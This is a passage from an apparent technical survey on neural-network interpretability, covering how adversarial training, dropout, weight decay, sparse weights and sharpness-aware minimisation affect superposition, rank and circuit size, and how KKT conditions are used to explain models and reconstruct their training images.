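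The evidence for the decreases is stronger than the evidence for the increases. Bereska and colleagues estimated each trend from measurements on both clean and attacked images, and the attacks became stronger as the training radius grew. If attacked images activate more SAE entries, as Gorton and Lewis found in their classifier, the count could rise without the network gaining any features. Bereska and colleagues note that the difference between measurements on clean and attacked images was sometimes negligible and sometimes substantial. Fitting the trend to clean images alone would remove this problem.

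Other parts of the pattern are also unsettled. Networks with two classes sometimes had fewer features than those with three, which does not fit the proposed rule. The statistical results were weaker for fully connected networks than for convolutional ones. A straight line describes the three-class results badly because the feature count rose before it fell.

#### Dropout

Dropout is a form of regularisation that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, so a network has to store important information in more than one place. Earlier work had found that this makes neurons respond to several features, but Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced superposition in small networks that computed parities of groups of four bits. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 90%, the number of effective features fell by up to half, and it fell most sharply in narrow networks.

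They suggest that copies of each feature take up room that other features would have used. A neuron can then have several meanings while the layer as a whole represents fewer features. But accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the network may have failed to learn some of the missing features.

### Whether the two results conflict

Both studies use SAEs, but lower reconstruction error and a higher effective feature count can occur together. Suppose a layer has 512 dimensions and each feature has its own direction. An ordinary network might use 100 features equally often, 16 at a time, and a robust network might use 200 features equally often, 8 at a time. The robust network has twice as many effective features, but an SAE limited to 8 active entries can reconstruct the robust network's layer perfectly, while one with the same limit misses half the signal in the ordinary network's layer.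 The increases in effective feature count that Bereska and colleagues report would not contradict the better reconstruction even if both results came from the same network.

Differences in the tasks could also reconcile the findings. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and ResNet18 is small by ImageNet standards, so it may be one of the networks that lose features because they have too little capacity for the task. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a network of similar design gained features in its late layers. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Bereska and colleagues did not measure ImageNet classifiers and their rule does not specify where networks should switch from gaining features to losing them. The width of the ImageNet networks is also uncertain, because Gorton and Lewis list stage widths from 256 to 2,048, which match the larger ResNet-50, whereas a standard ResNet18 has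 widths from 64 to 512.

An experiment could separate these explanations by applying both measures to the same networks. Researchers would train ResNet18 at several widths on the same ImageNet photographs, labelled with 10, 100 or 1,000 classes, at each of the four attack radii. They would then train identical SAEs on all the networks and record the reconstruction error, the effective count and the number of active entries per image, using only clean images. If capacity decides the outcome, the effective count should rise with the radius in wide networks with few classes and fall in narrow networks with many. If reconstruction error tracks superposition, the error and the effective count should rise and fall together. If the error fell everywhere, even where the count rose, it would probably reflect the number of features active on each image instead.

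This would still not show what happened to particular features. To find out, Bereska and colleagues propose training one SAE jointly on an ordinary and a robust network, so that features common to both share an entry in the SAE's dictionary. An analyst could then check whether the robust network had added variants of existing features or replaced them with new ones. An explanation of the ordinary network would remain largely valid for the robust one if features had only been added, but not if they had been replaced.

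### Attacking the weights instead of the image

Sharpness-aware minimisation has the same form as adversarial training, but the attack changes the weights. Training lowers the loss at the worst point within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\delta).$$

Sharpness-aware minimisation favours flat solutions. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, found that it also lowers feature rank, the number of dimensions in which a layer's activations mainly vary. They saw this in fully connected and convolutional networks and vision transformers, and in classification, regression and joint training on images and text.

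A calculation for a two-layer ReLU network suggests why. Suppose the output misses its target on one example by $r$, with a loss of $r^2/2$. If the change to the weights is small, the worst loss nearby is approximately

$$\tfrac12\big(|r|+\rho\,\|\nabla_\theta N(x)\|\big)^2,\qquad \|\nabla_\theta N(x)\|^2=\sum_{j\ \text{active}}\big(a_j^2+v_j^2\|x\|^2\big),$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ its output weight. Even when the network fits the example exactly, training still favours a smaller gradient. For an input of length 1, a neuron with an activation of 0.1 and an output weight of 1 adds only 0.1 to the output but 1.01 to the squared gradient. A neuron that is switched off adds nothing. If another neuron with an activation and output weight of 1 supplies the missing 0.1 by raising its activation to 1.1, the squared gradient for the pair falls from 3.01 to 2.21.

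Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that the method switched off many activations completely in two-layer networks, which directly lowered the rank. They found that this can also happen in deep networks, but that the lower rank there can have more complicated causes, especially with skip connections or attention.

The rank of a layer's activations can fall without the layer representing fewer features. If a layer represents 100 features and its activations go from using 50 dimensions to 25, the number of features per dimension doubles from two to four. Stevinson and colleagues saw a related effect with strong weight decay, which made the network represent the classes in fewer dimensions and made attacks follow the overlaps between classes more closely. To find out whether sharpness-aware minimisation makes a network easier to interpret, researchers would have to count its features as well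 as its dimensions.

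## Language models: weight decay, sparse weights and adversarial training

In language models, as in image classifiers, training can lower the rank of a network without making it easier to interpret. Weight decay, for example, lowers the rank of some attention matrices. Researchers have also trained some language models with most weights set to zero and others with attacks on their inputs. Only these last two kinds of experiment measured how much of the network an analyst would have to examine to explain a given behaviour.

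### Weight decay and the rank of attention

An attention head moves information between tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. Two matrix products determine what it does. The query-key product, $W_{QK}=W_K^\top W_Q$, sets how strongly one token attends to another through the score $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two tokens' activations. The value-projection product, $W_{VP}=W_PW_V$, sets what the head copies between them. If a product has low rank, the head uses only a few directions in the activations, so an analyst has fewer to examine.

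Han, Bordt and colleagues measured the rank of both products in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026). They trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and varied AdamW's decay coefficient, which is usually 0.1. Since singular values rarely reach exactly zero, the researchers used a pseudo-rank, the share of singular values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 95% of their total. If a matrix has singular values 10, 5, 4 and 1, the first three add up to 95% of the total, so its pseudo-rank is three out of four, or 75%.

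With a weight decay of 0.1, the query-key and value-projection products in an OLMo-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters both stayed near full rank. With a decay of 1.0, the rank of the query-key product fell by roughly half, but the value-projection product was still close to full rank. In the Llama-2 models, the value-projection rank hardly changed up to a decay of 1.0. At higher values it collapsed, and performance dropped sharply.

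These measurements limit what an analyst can infer from theory. A squared penalty on two matrices acts as an unsquared penalty on the singular values of their product, so weight decay should remove the smaller singular values. That argument applies equally to both products, so it doesn't explain why only one of them would change much. An analyst also can't use it to work out how strong the decay must be, and at the usual strength the effect was small. The released OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters, trained on far more text, is also nearly full rank.

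Settings other than the decay coefficient also affect rank. When Han and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models on seven times as much text with a decay of 0.1, the ranks were lower than in either the shorter runs or the released model. They suspect the cause is the learning-rate schedule, which was different in the longer runs.

Han and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the activations, one to recognise whether a film review was positive and another to identify the topic of a news article. Accuracy generally rose with weight decay at every layer. This is some evidence that this information became easier to read from the activations, but a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

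More weight decay also narrowed the gap between the losses on new and training text, so the models overfitted less. In the longer runs, raising decay from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the loss on new text from 2.61 to 2.71, yet the model performed better after fine-tuning on new tasks. Han and colleagues conjecture that the lower query-key rank keeps the model from fitting noise in its training data, but they did not test this by changing the rank alone.

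#### Penalising rank directly

*Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) modifies weight decay to push matrices towards low rank. Ordinary decay multiplies all the singular values of a matrix by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. A 1% step turns 10, 1 and 0.1 into 9.9, 0.99 and 0.099. Spectral decay subtracts the same amount from each value. Subtracting 0.05 gives 9.95, 0.95 and 0.05, so the smallest value shrinks by half and the largest by only 0.5%.

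They measured effective rank with the same entropy formula that Bereska and colleagues used to count features, applied to singular values. In a language model with 257 million parameters, a spectral decay of 0.7 reduced the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.1%. In a model trained with a decay of 1, they could cut each matrix down to its effective rank with little loss of quality, but quality fell sharply when they cut further. Effective rank was therefore a reasonable guide to how many directions the model needed.

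Spectral decay also reduced memorisation. Andriianov and colleagues trained small networks on 3,000 handwritten digits after randomly replacing 60% of the labels. With spectral decay, accuracy on clean test images was up to 17.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary decay. On four text-classification tasks, the largest gain was 4.6 points.

These effects depended on the optimiser and on when the decay began. With Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, lowering the rank raised the loss much more steeply than with Adam. For the same reduction in rank, adding spectral decay during a short fine-tuning stage also raised the loss more than using it throughout training. Andriianov and colleagues tested compression and resistance to noise, but not whether the models were easier to interpret.

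#### Reading a network through its largest singular values

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, suggests that researchers may be able to interpret a network through the directions with the largest singular values in its weight matrices. He trained an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model. More weight decay lowered effective rank in all four, until very strong decay shrank the weights to almost zero. When he removed the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last, without retraining, the networks performed nearly as well as before.

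He also found that networks trained on random labels had higher ranks than those trained on correct labels. Rank may therefore help show whether a network has memorised its data, even if it provides little information about individual features.

Following a direction through the network is harder. Yunis found that in practical networks the main directions of neighbouring layers align only weakly, except in the language model with the strongest weight decay. In the deep linear networks discussed earlier, these directions line up, so an analyst could trace one from input to output.

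A low-rank matrix does not show which features it represents, either. In the toy model that arranges five features as a pentagon, the matrix $W^\top W$, which connects the five inputs to the five outputs, has rank two, and its two nonzero singular values both equal 2.5. A singular value decomposition returns two directions that each mix several features, and because the singular values are equal, rotating the pair gives an equally good description of the matrix. An analyst could not tell from any such pair that the model represents five features. When the singular values differ, the decomposition is unique up to sign, but its directions are still at right angles, whereas features in superposition overlap.

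An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability research series, describes a related problem in transformers. Features interact through low-dimensional projections, so the connections between them must also overlap. This overlap can produce interference weights, which appear to connect features strongly but are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or harm it. For example, the weights might connect a feature for French cooking to one for Python brackets, although the two never occur together. If stronger decay halves the rank without reducing the number of features, it could make this interference worse. Weight decay has measurably changed language models, but the linear classifiers are the only evidence here that it made them easier to read.

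### Forcing most weights to zero

Setting most weights to exactly zero deals with interference more directly, because a missing connection needs no explanation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models this way on Python code. After each AdamW update, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started by keeping all the weights and gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The team also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero.

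Training with sparse weights limits the number of nonzero weights but, unlike weight decay, does not penalise large ones. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, the list of activations to which every layer adds its output. Spreading one concept over many channels would use up connections that the model needs elsewhere.

#### Circuit size

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. The nodes of these circuits are single neurons, attention channels, and places where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel, and each edge is one nonzero weight. The researchers fixed every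 node outside the circuit at its average activation.

At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model. When Gao and colleagues removed a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact, performance fell severely, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

For a model of fixed size, increasing the proportion of weights that were zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions. In a wider model, there are more possible positions for each connection, and each neuron has fewer connections on average.

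#### Two circuits

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at either kind of opening quotation mark. A second neuron becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. That value favours a double closing mark if positive and a single one if negative.

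The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the model, and this task uses nine of them. The other 32 may serve other purposes, so explaining this behaviour does not fully explain the neurons. Gao and colleagues found that only some nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training data.

A second circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average passes a threshold. This explanation predicts that the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because more tokens dilute the average. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 40 tokens average only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues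 confirmed that the whole model made this mistake and found that dense models of similar ability did too.

#### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main comparison on models trained on short stories. The sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was less pronounced.

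Drori also showed that the search can produce a circuit that does not describe the original model. In one test, the correct continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male name. The model had no reason to learn this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task of choosing "she" or "he" took about 10 nodes. Pruning can evidently build a new mechanism from parts that do something else in the full model.

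Another test used sentences with two names, in which the correct pronoun matched the first. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it was not using this shortcut. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found circuits that failed almost completely on sentences where the names had the same gender.

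Part of the problem comes from layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. After pruning, the few remaining nodes may contribute only weakly to the correct answer, but normalisation amplifies their signal. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, but this did not reliably make them behave like the full model on new sentences.

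Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the simple pronoun task. These results make the 16-fold difference uncertain because it compares circuits found by pruning. The bracket circuit has better support because the mistake predicted from it also appeared in the unpruned model.

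*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This result concerns what single weights do rather than the size of a pruned circuit, so it is further evidence that sparse training makes the network itself easier to explain.

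Dense models may also be less tangled than the 16-fold difference suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons (those between attention layers) give as sparse a feature basis as sparse autoencoders do. If so, dense models may be hard to explain partly because of which units researchers choose to analyse.

#### The cost

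Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights needs matrices with 10 billion entries. During training, Gao and colleagues still calculated gradients and kept Adam's running estimates for the zero entries, so the zeros saved little work. They struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

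Leo Gao, the paper's first author, writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the method is a straightforward way to rule out interference weights but comes at a "terrible cost". He accepts the drawback of having to pretrain a special model because the circuits are so clean.

To use the method on an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it and learn to translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. They also train the sparse model so that the dense model's predictions change little when the sparse model does part of the calculation. The results are preliminary, and two models with matching activations and predictions may still compute them differently.

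### Adversarial training of GPT-2

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested whether adversarial training, which is not designed to make models interpretable, makes a language model's features and circuits simpler. Elimadi trained seven copies of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. One copy received ordinary training, and the other six also trained on attacked inputs.

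The attack alters the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, because a word cannot be changed by a small amount. It takes ten steps along the gradient and can move each embedding by up to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length. The loss on attacked text makes up 20% or 50% of the training objective.

Elimadi started from a trained model because GPT-2 had not learned the main task reliably when he trained it from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens. His experiment therefore shows how adversarial training changes circuits that ordinary training has already formed. A model trained adversarially from the start might develop different circuits.

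#### Choosing comparable models

The main task was indirect object identification, the Mary-and-John sentence completion described earlier. All seven models completed at least 99.4% of 1,000 prompts correctly, so differences in their circuits could not be due to large differences in ability.

Elimadi also checked whether the models resisted stronger attacks, since a model can appear robust because one gradient step fails to find a harmful change that ten steps would find. He required the losses under one-step and ten-step attacks to differ by no more than 0.10, and four of the six adversarially trained models passed. His main comparison used the most robust of these four, which was trained with the largest attack and equal weight on clean and attacked text. The ten-step attack raised its loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary model.

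#### Features

Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on the activations entering the eighth of the model's 12 blocks. Each autoencoder had 12,288 entries, with an average of 32 active per token. Reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model than for the ordinary one, and about 12% lower when every activation vector was scaled to the same length. Across all seven models, though, the error did not fall steadily as robustness increased. At the two larger attack sizes, models that gave less weight to attacked text had slightly lower errors than their more robust counterparts.

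On the main task, 1,196 SAE features were active at the relevant tokens in the robust model and 1,612 in the ordinary one. The SAEs had the same average number of active features per token over general text, so the robust model either activated fewer features at each of these tokens or used the same ones on more of the prompts. The reduction appeared in all three pairs of SAEs that Elimadi trained from different random starts.

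He then estimated how much each feature contributed to the answer. In the robust model, 276 features made up 90% of the total contribution, compared with 343 in the ordinary one, so an analyst would have fewer features to inspect. These were similar shares of the active features, 23% in the robust model and 21% in the ordinary one, so the contributions were not concentrated in a smaller proportion of features.

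Elimadi also measured the spread of the activations without an SAE and found that their variance was concentrated in fewer directions in more robust models. A summary of the singular values of the weights ranged only from 2.923 to 2.934 across the seven models, so looking at it alone would not have revealed the differences in the activations.

#### Circuits

To find circuits, Elimadi treated each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers as a node. There are 32,491 possible edges between them and the model's input and output. He used gradients to estimate how strongly each edge affected the answer on 200 prompts. He then kept the $k$ edges with the largest estimated effects and gave all the others the values they take when the two names are swapped. If $Y$ is the lead of the correct name over the wrong one, the faithfulness of the circuit is

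$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{swapped})}{Y(\text{normal})-Y(\text{swapped})}.$$

Suppose the lead is 4 on normal prompts and $-4$ when all edges carry the swapped values. A circuit with a lead of 3.2 recovers 7.2 of the 8 points, so its faithfulness is 90%. The table gives the smallest circuit Elimadi tested that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness required | Edges, ordinary model | Edges, robust model |
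|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi counts a circuit as faithful only at 85% or above, so he gives little weight to the ordinary model's advantage at 70%. He concludes that simpler activations do not always mean smaller circuits, but that adversarial training greatly reduces the number of edges needed to match the full model closely.

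The sizes in the table are approximate because, after 512 edges, he tested 1,000 and then kept doubling up to 16,000. At 90% faithfulness, the ordinary model needs between 2,000 and 4,000 edges and the robust model between 512 and 1,000, so the true ratio could be from about 2 to 8. At 95%, it could be from 4 to 16.

The full measurements show how much the comparison depends on the threshold.

| Edges kept | Faithfulness, ordinary model | Faithfulness, robust model |
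|---|---|---|
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

Both models need 1,000 edges to reach 87% faithfulness, but the ordinary model needs 8,000 to reach 91%. A small change in the required faithfulness can therefore multiply the size of the ordinary model's circuit.

The robust model's faithfulness also falls from 97% to 92% when its circuit grows from 2,000 to 4,000 edges. If we required a circuit to stay above 95% as we added more edges, the robust model would need 8,000 and the ordinary model 16,000. The robust model's circuit would then be half the size of the ordinary model's, rather than an eighth.

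#### Replication and limits

Elimadi repeated the measurements on the other adversarially trained models. All six reached 90% faithfulness with 1,000 or 2,000 edges and 95% with 2,000, so the result does not depend on one attack strength. However, he compared all six with the same ordinary model. If that model had an unusually large circuit, every comparison would exaggerate the effect of adversarial training.

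In a second pair of models, trained on a different collection of web text called FineWeb, the robust model again needed fewer edges at high faithfulness. It needed 1,000 edges for 90% faithfulness and 2,000 for 95%, compared with 4,000 and 8,000 for the ordinary model, though its advantage at 95% was smaller than in the first pair. At 70%, the robust model also needed fewer edges (512 compared with 1,000), whereas in the first pair the ordinary model had needed fewer. The ordinary model's lead at low faithfulness is therefore less reliable than the robust model's lead at high faithfulness.

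Both replications come from Elimadi's own paper and use GPT-2 Small. He did not train several ordinary models from different random seeds or repeat the circuit search on different sets of prompts, so we don't know how much circuit size would vary if adversarial training stayed the same.

In his second task, the model had to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The score is the probability the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the rest. The ordinary model scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442. The robust model again needed fewer edges to reach 95% faithfulness, 2,000 against 8,000, but both models needed 256 to reach 90%. Since the robust model was much worse at the task, its smaller circuit could reflect a weaker ability. Elimadi does not use this task as evidence for his main claim.

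His way of measuring circuits could also favour robust models. Edges outside the circuit carry values from prompts with the names swapped, and these values disturb the calculation. A model trained to withstand disturbed embeddings may tolerate them better, even if its normal mechanism is no simpler. This would matter most when the faithfulness target is high, because many small disturbances can keep a circuit just below it. Researchers could test this by replacing the swapped-name values with each edge's average value, or by measuring how much random noise on those edges changes each model's answers.

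Each edge also connects whole attention heads or MLP layers, whereas an edge in the sparse transformers is a single weight. An analyst would still have to explain what happens inside those heads and layers. Even the robust model's 1,000-edge circuit is too large to follow by hand, but a researcher can directly read the nine weights in the quotation-mark circuit.

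## Explaining a model from its parameters: the argument and the objections

A circuit search starts with a finished network and looks for the parts that matter. Someone who knows how the network was trained could instead start from the objective and work out what the weights must look like. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Training brings the weights close to a solution of a known objective.
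2. Solutions of that objective have a known form.
3. The trained weights therefore have nearly that form.
4. The form tells us what the network computes, including on new inputs.

Every step holds for the two-weight network in the first section. With a squared penalty, gradient descent ends near a solution, and every solution has two equal weights whose product is $6-\lambda$. The network therefore computes about $(6-\lambda)x$ for any $x$, although it was trained only on $x=1$. The derivation of cosine features for modular addition comes close to this on a harder task. For larger networks, there are serious objections to every step.

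### Getting close to a solution

Without a penalty, practical training stops well short of the limiting direction. A tiny gradient doesn't show that the weights have reached that direction, because the gradient shrinks with the loss wherever the weights point.

Weight decay largely solves this problem, as Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues explain in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023). The section on penalties gave a formula for the weights that holds wherever the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. If the gradient is a small vector $g$ instead, the weights differ from the formula's value by exactly $g/(2\lambda)$. Suppose the weights have length 10 and $g$ has length 0.001. With $\lambda=0.001$, the difference has length 0.5, which is 5% of the weights' length, and with $\lambda=0.0001$ it rises to 50%. Anyone with the training data can calculate $g$ and check how well the formula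 holds.

This reply does not cover every case, because developers often stop training large language models while the loss is still falling, so $g$ may not be small. The relevant objective also depends on the optimiser. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) builds on theorems for smooth homogeneous networks in which each optimiser favours a large margin relative to a different measure of the weights' size. The measure is the sum of the squared weights for gradient descent, the largest singular value in any layer for Muon, and the largest single weight for an idealised version of Adam. An analyst who assumed the wrong optimiser would therefore check the weights against the wrong condition.

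### Knowing the form

The most general forms are the least informative about the network. The weighted sum of gradients, for example, describes good and bad solutions equally well. More informative results, such as single-frequency neurons, have needed a separate proof for each kind of task and architecture. For regression, no useful function of the weights describes exactly which solutions training favours, even for a single ReLU neuron.

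Approximate or conditional results may still be enough. Vardi reports that if a single ReLU neuron starts from zero and training fits the data, its weight vector is at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits. For two-layer ReLU networks with orthogonal training examples, training from suitable starting weights reaches a solution with the smallest total norm.

Theorists have also relaxed the requirement that the network be homogeneous. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2025 result on nearly homogeneous networks. The result implies that only the highest power in a polynomial activation affects the limiting direction. With the activation $t^3+t$, multiplying a neuron's input by 10 multiplies the first term by 1,000 and the second by 10, so as the weights grow, the network behaves increasingly like one with the activation $t^3$.

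### From the form to the trained weights

An objective can have several kinds of solution, so an analyst who knows only that the weights are near a solution does not know which one. In the earlier ReLU example, one shared neuron and two separate neurons both satisfied the KKT conditions. Similarly, transformers with circular embeddings can add using either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

Small departures from the expected form can matter too. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, adversarial training barely changes the direction of a neuron's weights, but the network withstands attacks only after that training. An analyst who treated the change as noise would miss the cause of the vulnerability.

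The best reply is that an analyst can treat the form as a specific hypothesis and check it in the weights. Morwani and colleagues, for example, measured the share of each neuron's energy that lay at one frequency, which was about 0.9 in their ReLU network. An analyst would then have to show that the remaining tenth cannot change the network's answers.

### From the weights to new inputs

In a homogeneous network of order $L$, the dot product of the weights with the gradient $\nabla_\theta N(x)$ equals $L\,N(x)$. Substituting the KKT formula for the weights gives the output on any input:

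$$N(x)=\frac1L\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\;\nabla_\theta N(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta N(x).$$

Each training example on the margin pushes the output towards its own label by an amount that depends on how similar its gradient is to the new input's. For example, the linear classifier with weights $0.25\,(2,0)+1\,(0,1)$ gives the new input $(1,1)$ a score of $0.25\times2+1\times1=1.5$.

This does explain the linear classifier, because the similarity is just a dot product between inputs. In a deep network, the similarity depends on the trained weights. The formula could show that the network labels a photograph "cat" because it treats the photograph like 12 particular training photographs, but not why it treats them alike. In modular addition, the symmetry of the task determines the features, which in turn determine the similarity. No comparable result is available for photographs or text, so in those cases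 the formula links predictions to training examples without describing the mechanism.

### Recovering training images

The KKT formula does have one striking use in networks trained on photographs. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, ran it in reverse. They held the trained weights fixed and searched for inputs $\hat x_i$ and coefficients $\alpha_i$ that would account for them:

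$$\min_{\hat x_i,\,\alpha_i}\ \Big\|\theta-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta N(\hat x_i)\Big\|^2 .$$

Haim and colleagues added penalties for negative coefficients and for pixel values outside the allowed range. The search does not require knowing the exact number of training examples, because spare candidates can have a coefficient of zero or duplicate others. They used at least twice as many candidates as examples and assigned each of the two labels to half of the candidates.

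They first tried this on 20 points around a circle with alternating labels. The search started from 100 random candidates, with no restriction on the inputs, and recovered all 20 points with a little noise. They then trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 500 images, to separate odd from even digits or vehicles from animals. The search recovered dozens of images that closely resembled training images. At most three or four of the first layer's 1,000 weight vectors looked like a training image, so displaying the weights would have revealed very little of the training data.

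Counting equations and unknowns suggests why recovery is possible. The vehicle-and-animal network has about 4.07 million weights, each giving one equation, while the 500 images and their coefficients contribute only about 1.54 million unknowns. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) presents the same count as the theoretical basis for these attacks.

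The good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the formula predicts. This is evidence that real training can come close enough to a KKT point for the formula to be useful. But to get that close, Haim and colleagues trained for a million passes, used every image at each step and started the first layer with tiny weights.

#### Larger networks and other tasks

Buzaglo and colleagues found that weight decay removed the need for tiny starting weights, and at some strengths increased the number of recoverable images. It also allowed recovery from a network with a convolutional layer, where the original method had failed. They extended the method to regression and to more than two classes. Of 500 training images, they recovered 101 well from a ten-class network and 40 well from a two-class network, probably because more classes put more images on the margin. They also recovered some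 images from a network trained on 5,000. None of their networks had skip connections or were trained with data augmentation.

*Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (Oz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) recovered higher-resolution images. They trained small classifiers with weight decay on the outputs of large pretrained image models such as CLIP. Each classifier had one hidden layer of 500 neurons and was usually trained on 100 images. The search recovered the pretrained model's outputs for the training images, and a second procedure converted those outputs back into images. Most of the two-class classifiers were over 95% accurate on new images, so recovery does not require a network that generalises badly. However, the formula applied only to the small classifier and did not explain the large model underneath it.

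*ImpMIA* (2025) describes all such attacks as limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks. It uses the KKT conditions for the easier task of deciding which examples in a given pool were in the training set.

#### When other data would fit the same weights

Haim and colleagues acknowledged that they had no guarantee of a unique answer. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that two-layer ReLU networks can have infinitely many answers. If two training examples have the same label and activate the same neurons, a single weighted average can replace them. If their coefficients are 1 and 3, for instance, the replacement is a quarter of the first example plus three quarters of the second, and its coefficient is 4.

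We can also split an example in two. Suppose a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. The first layer then gives that pixel zero weight at a KKT point. We could replace one image with two copies whose corner pixels are 1,000 and $-1{,}000$, each with half the original coefficient, and the formula would still hold. More generally, if the training examples do not span the whole input space, some alternative data sets lie arbitrarily far from the real one.

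Limiting the range of pixel values helps the search because ordinary images cannot contain values such as 1,000. Refael and colleagues tested how much knowing the range matters by shifting all the training images by a constant that the search did not take into account. With a shift of 0.5, the search found only vague traces of a few images, and with a shift of 5 it failed entirely.

They also prove that the closer a network is to a KKT point, the further its examples can be split, and conclude that longer training makes recovery harder. Haim and colleagues had found that longer training improved their reconstructions. The results are compatible because the proof considers alternatives with unrestricted inputs, while Haim and colleagues limited the pixel range. With that limit, a more accurate formula can help the search even though it permits more alternatives outside the range.

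#### When the weights hold less information

Shen and colleagues show that the activation function also affects what can be recovered. A two-layer linear network's KKT conditions depend on the data only through one weighted sum of the examples. With squared activations, they depend on the data only through the matrix $M=\sum_i\alpha_iy_i\,x_ix_i^\top$. With cubes or higher powers, the margin examples can be recovered exactly, apart from exceptional cases, if they are linearly independent unit vectors and the network has enough neurons. For cubes, the width that Shen and colleagues call moderate is at least $d(d+1)/2$ neurons for inputs with $d$ coordinates, which is 55 neurons for 10 coordinates and 307,720 for a 784-pixel image of a digit.

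Habani and colleagues found a similar difference between optimisers. With gradient descent, the gradient sum must match the whole weight vector. Under Adam's idealised condition, the sum must be zero for every weight smaller than the largest, and for the largest weights it must match only the weight's sign. The target therefore doesn't include the exact values of the smaller weights. In tests with 500 images, networks trained with Muon usually gave the best reconstructions and those trained with Adam the worst, although the order of Muon and SGD depended on the architecture and the amount of data.

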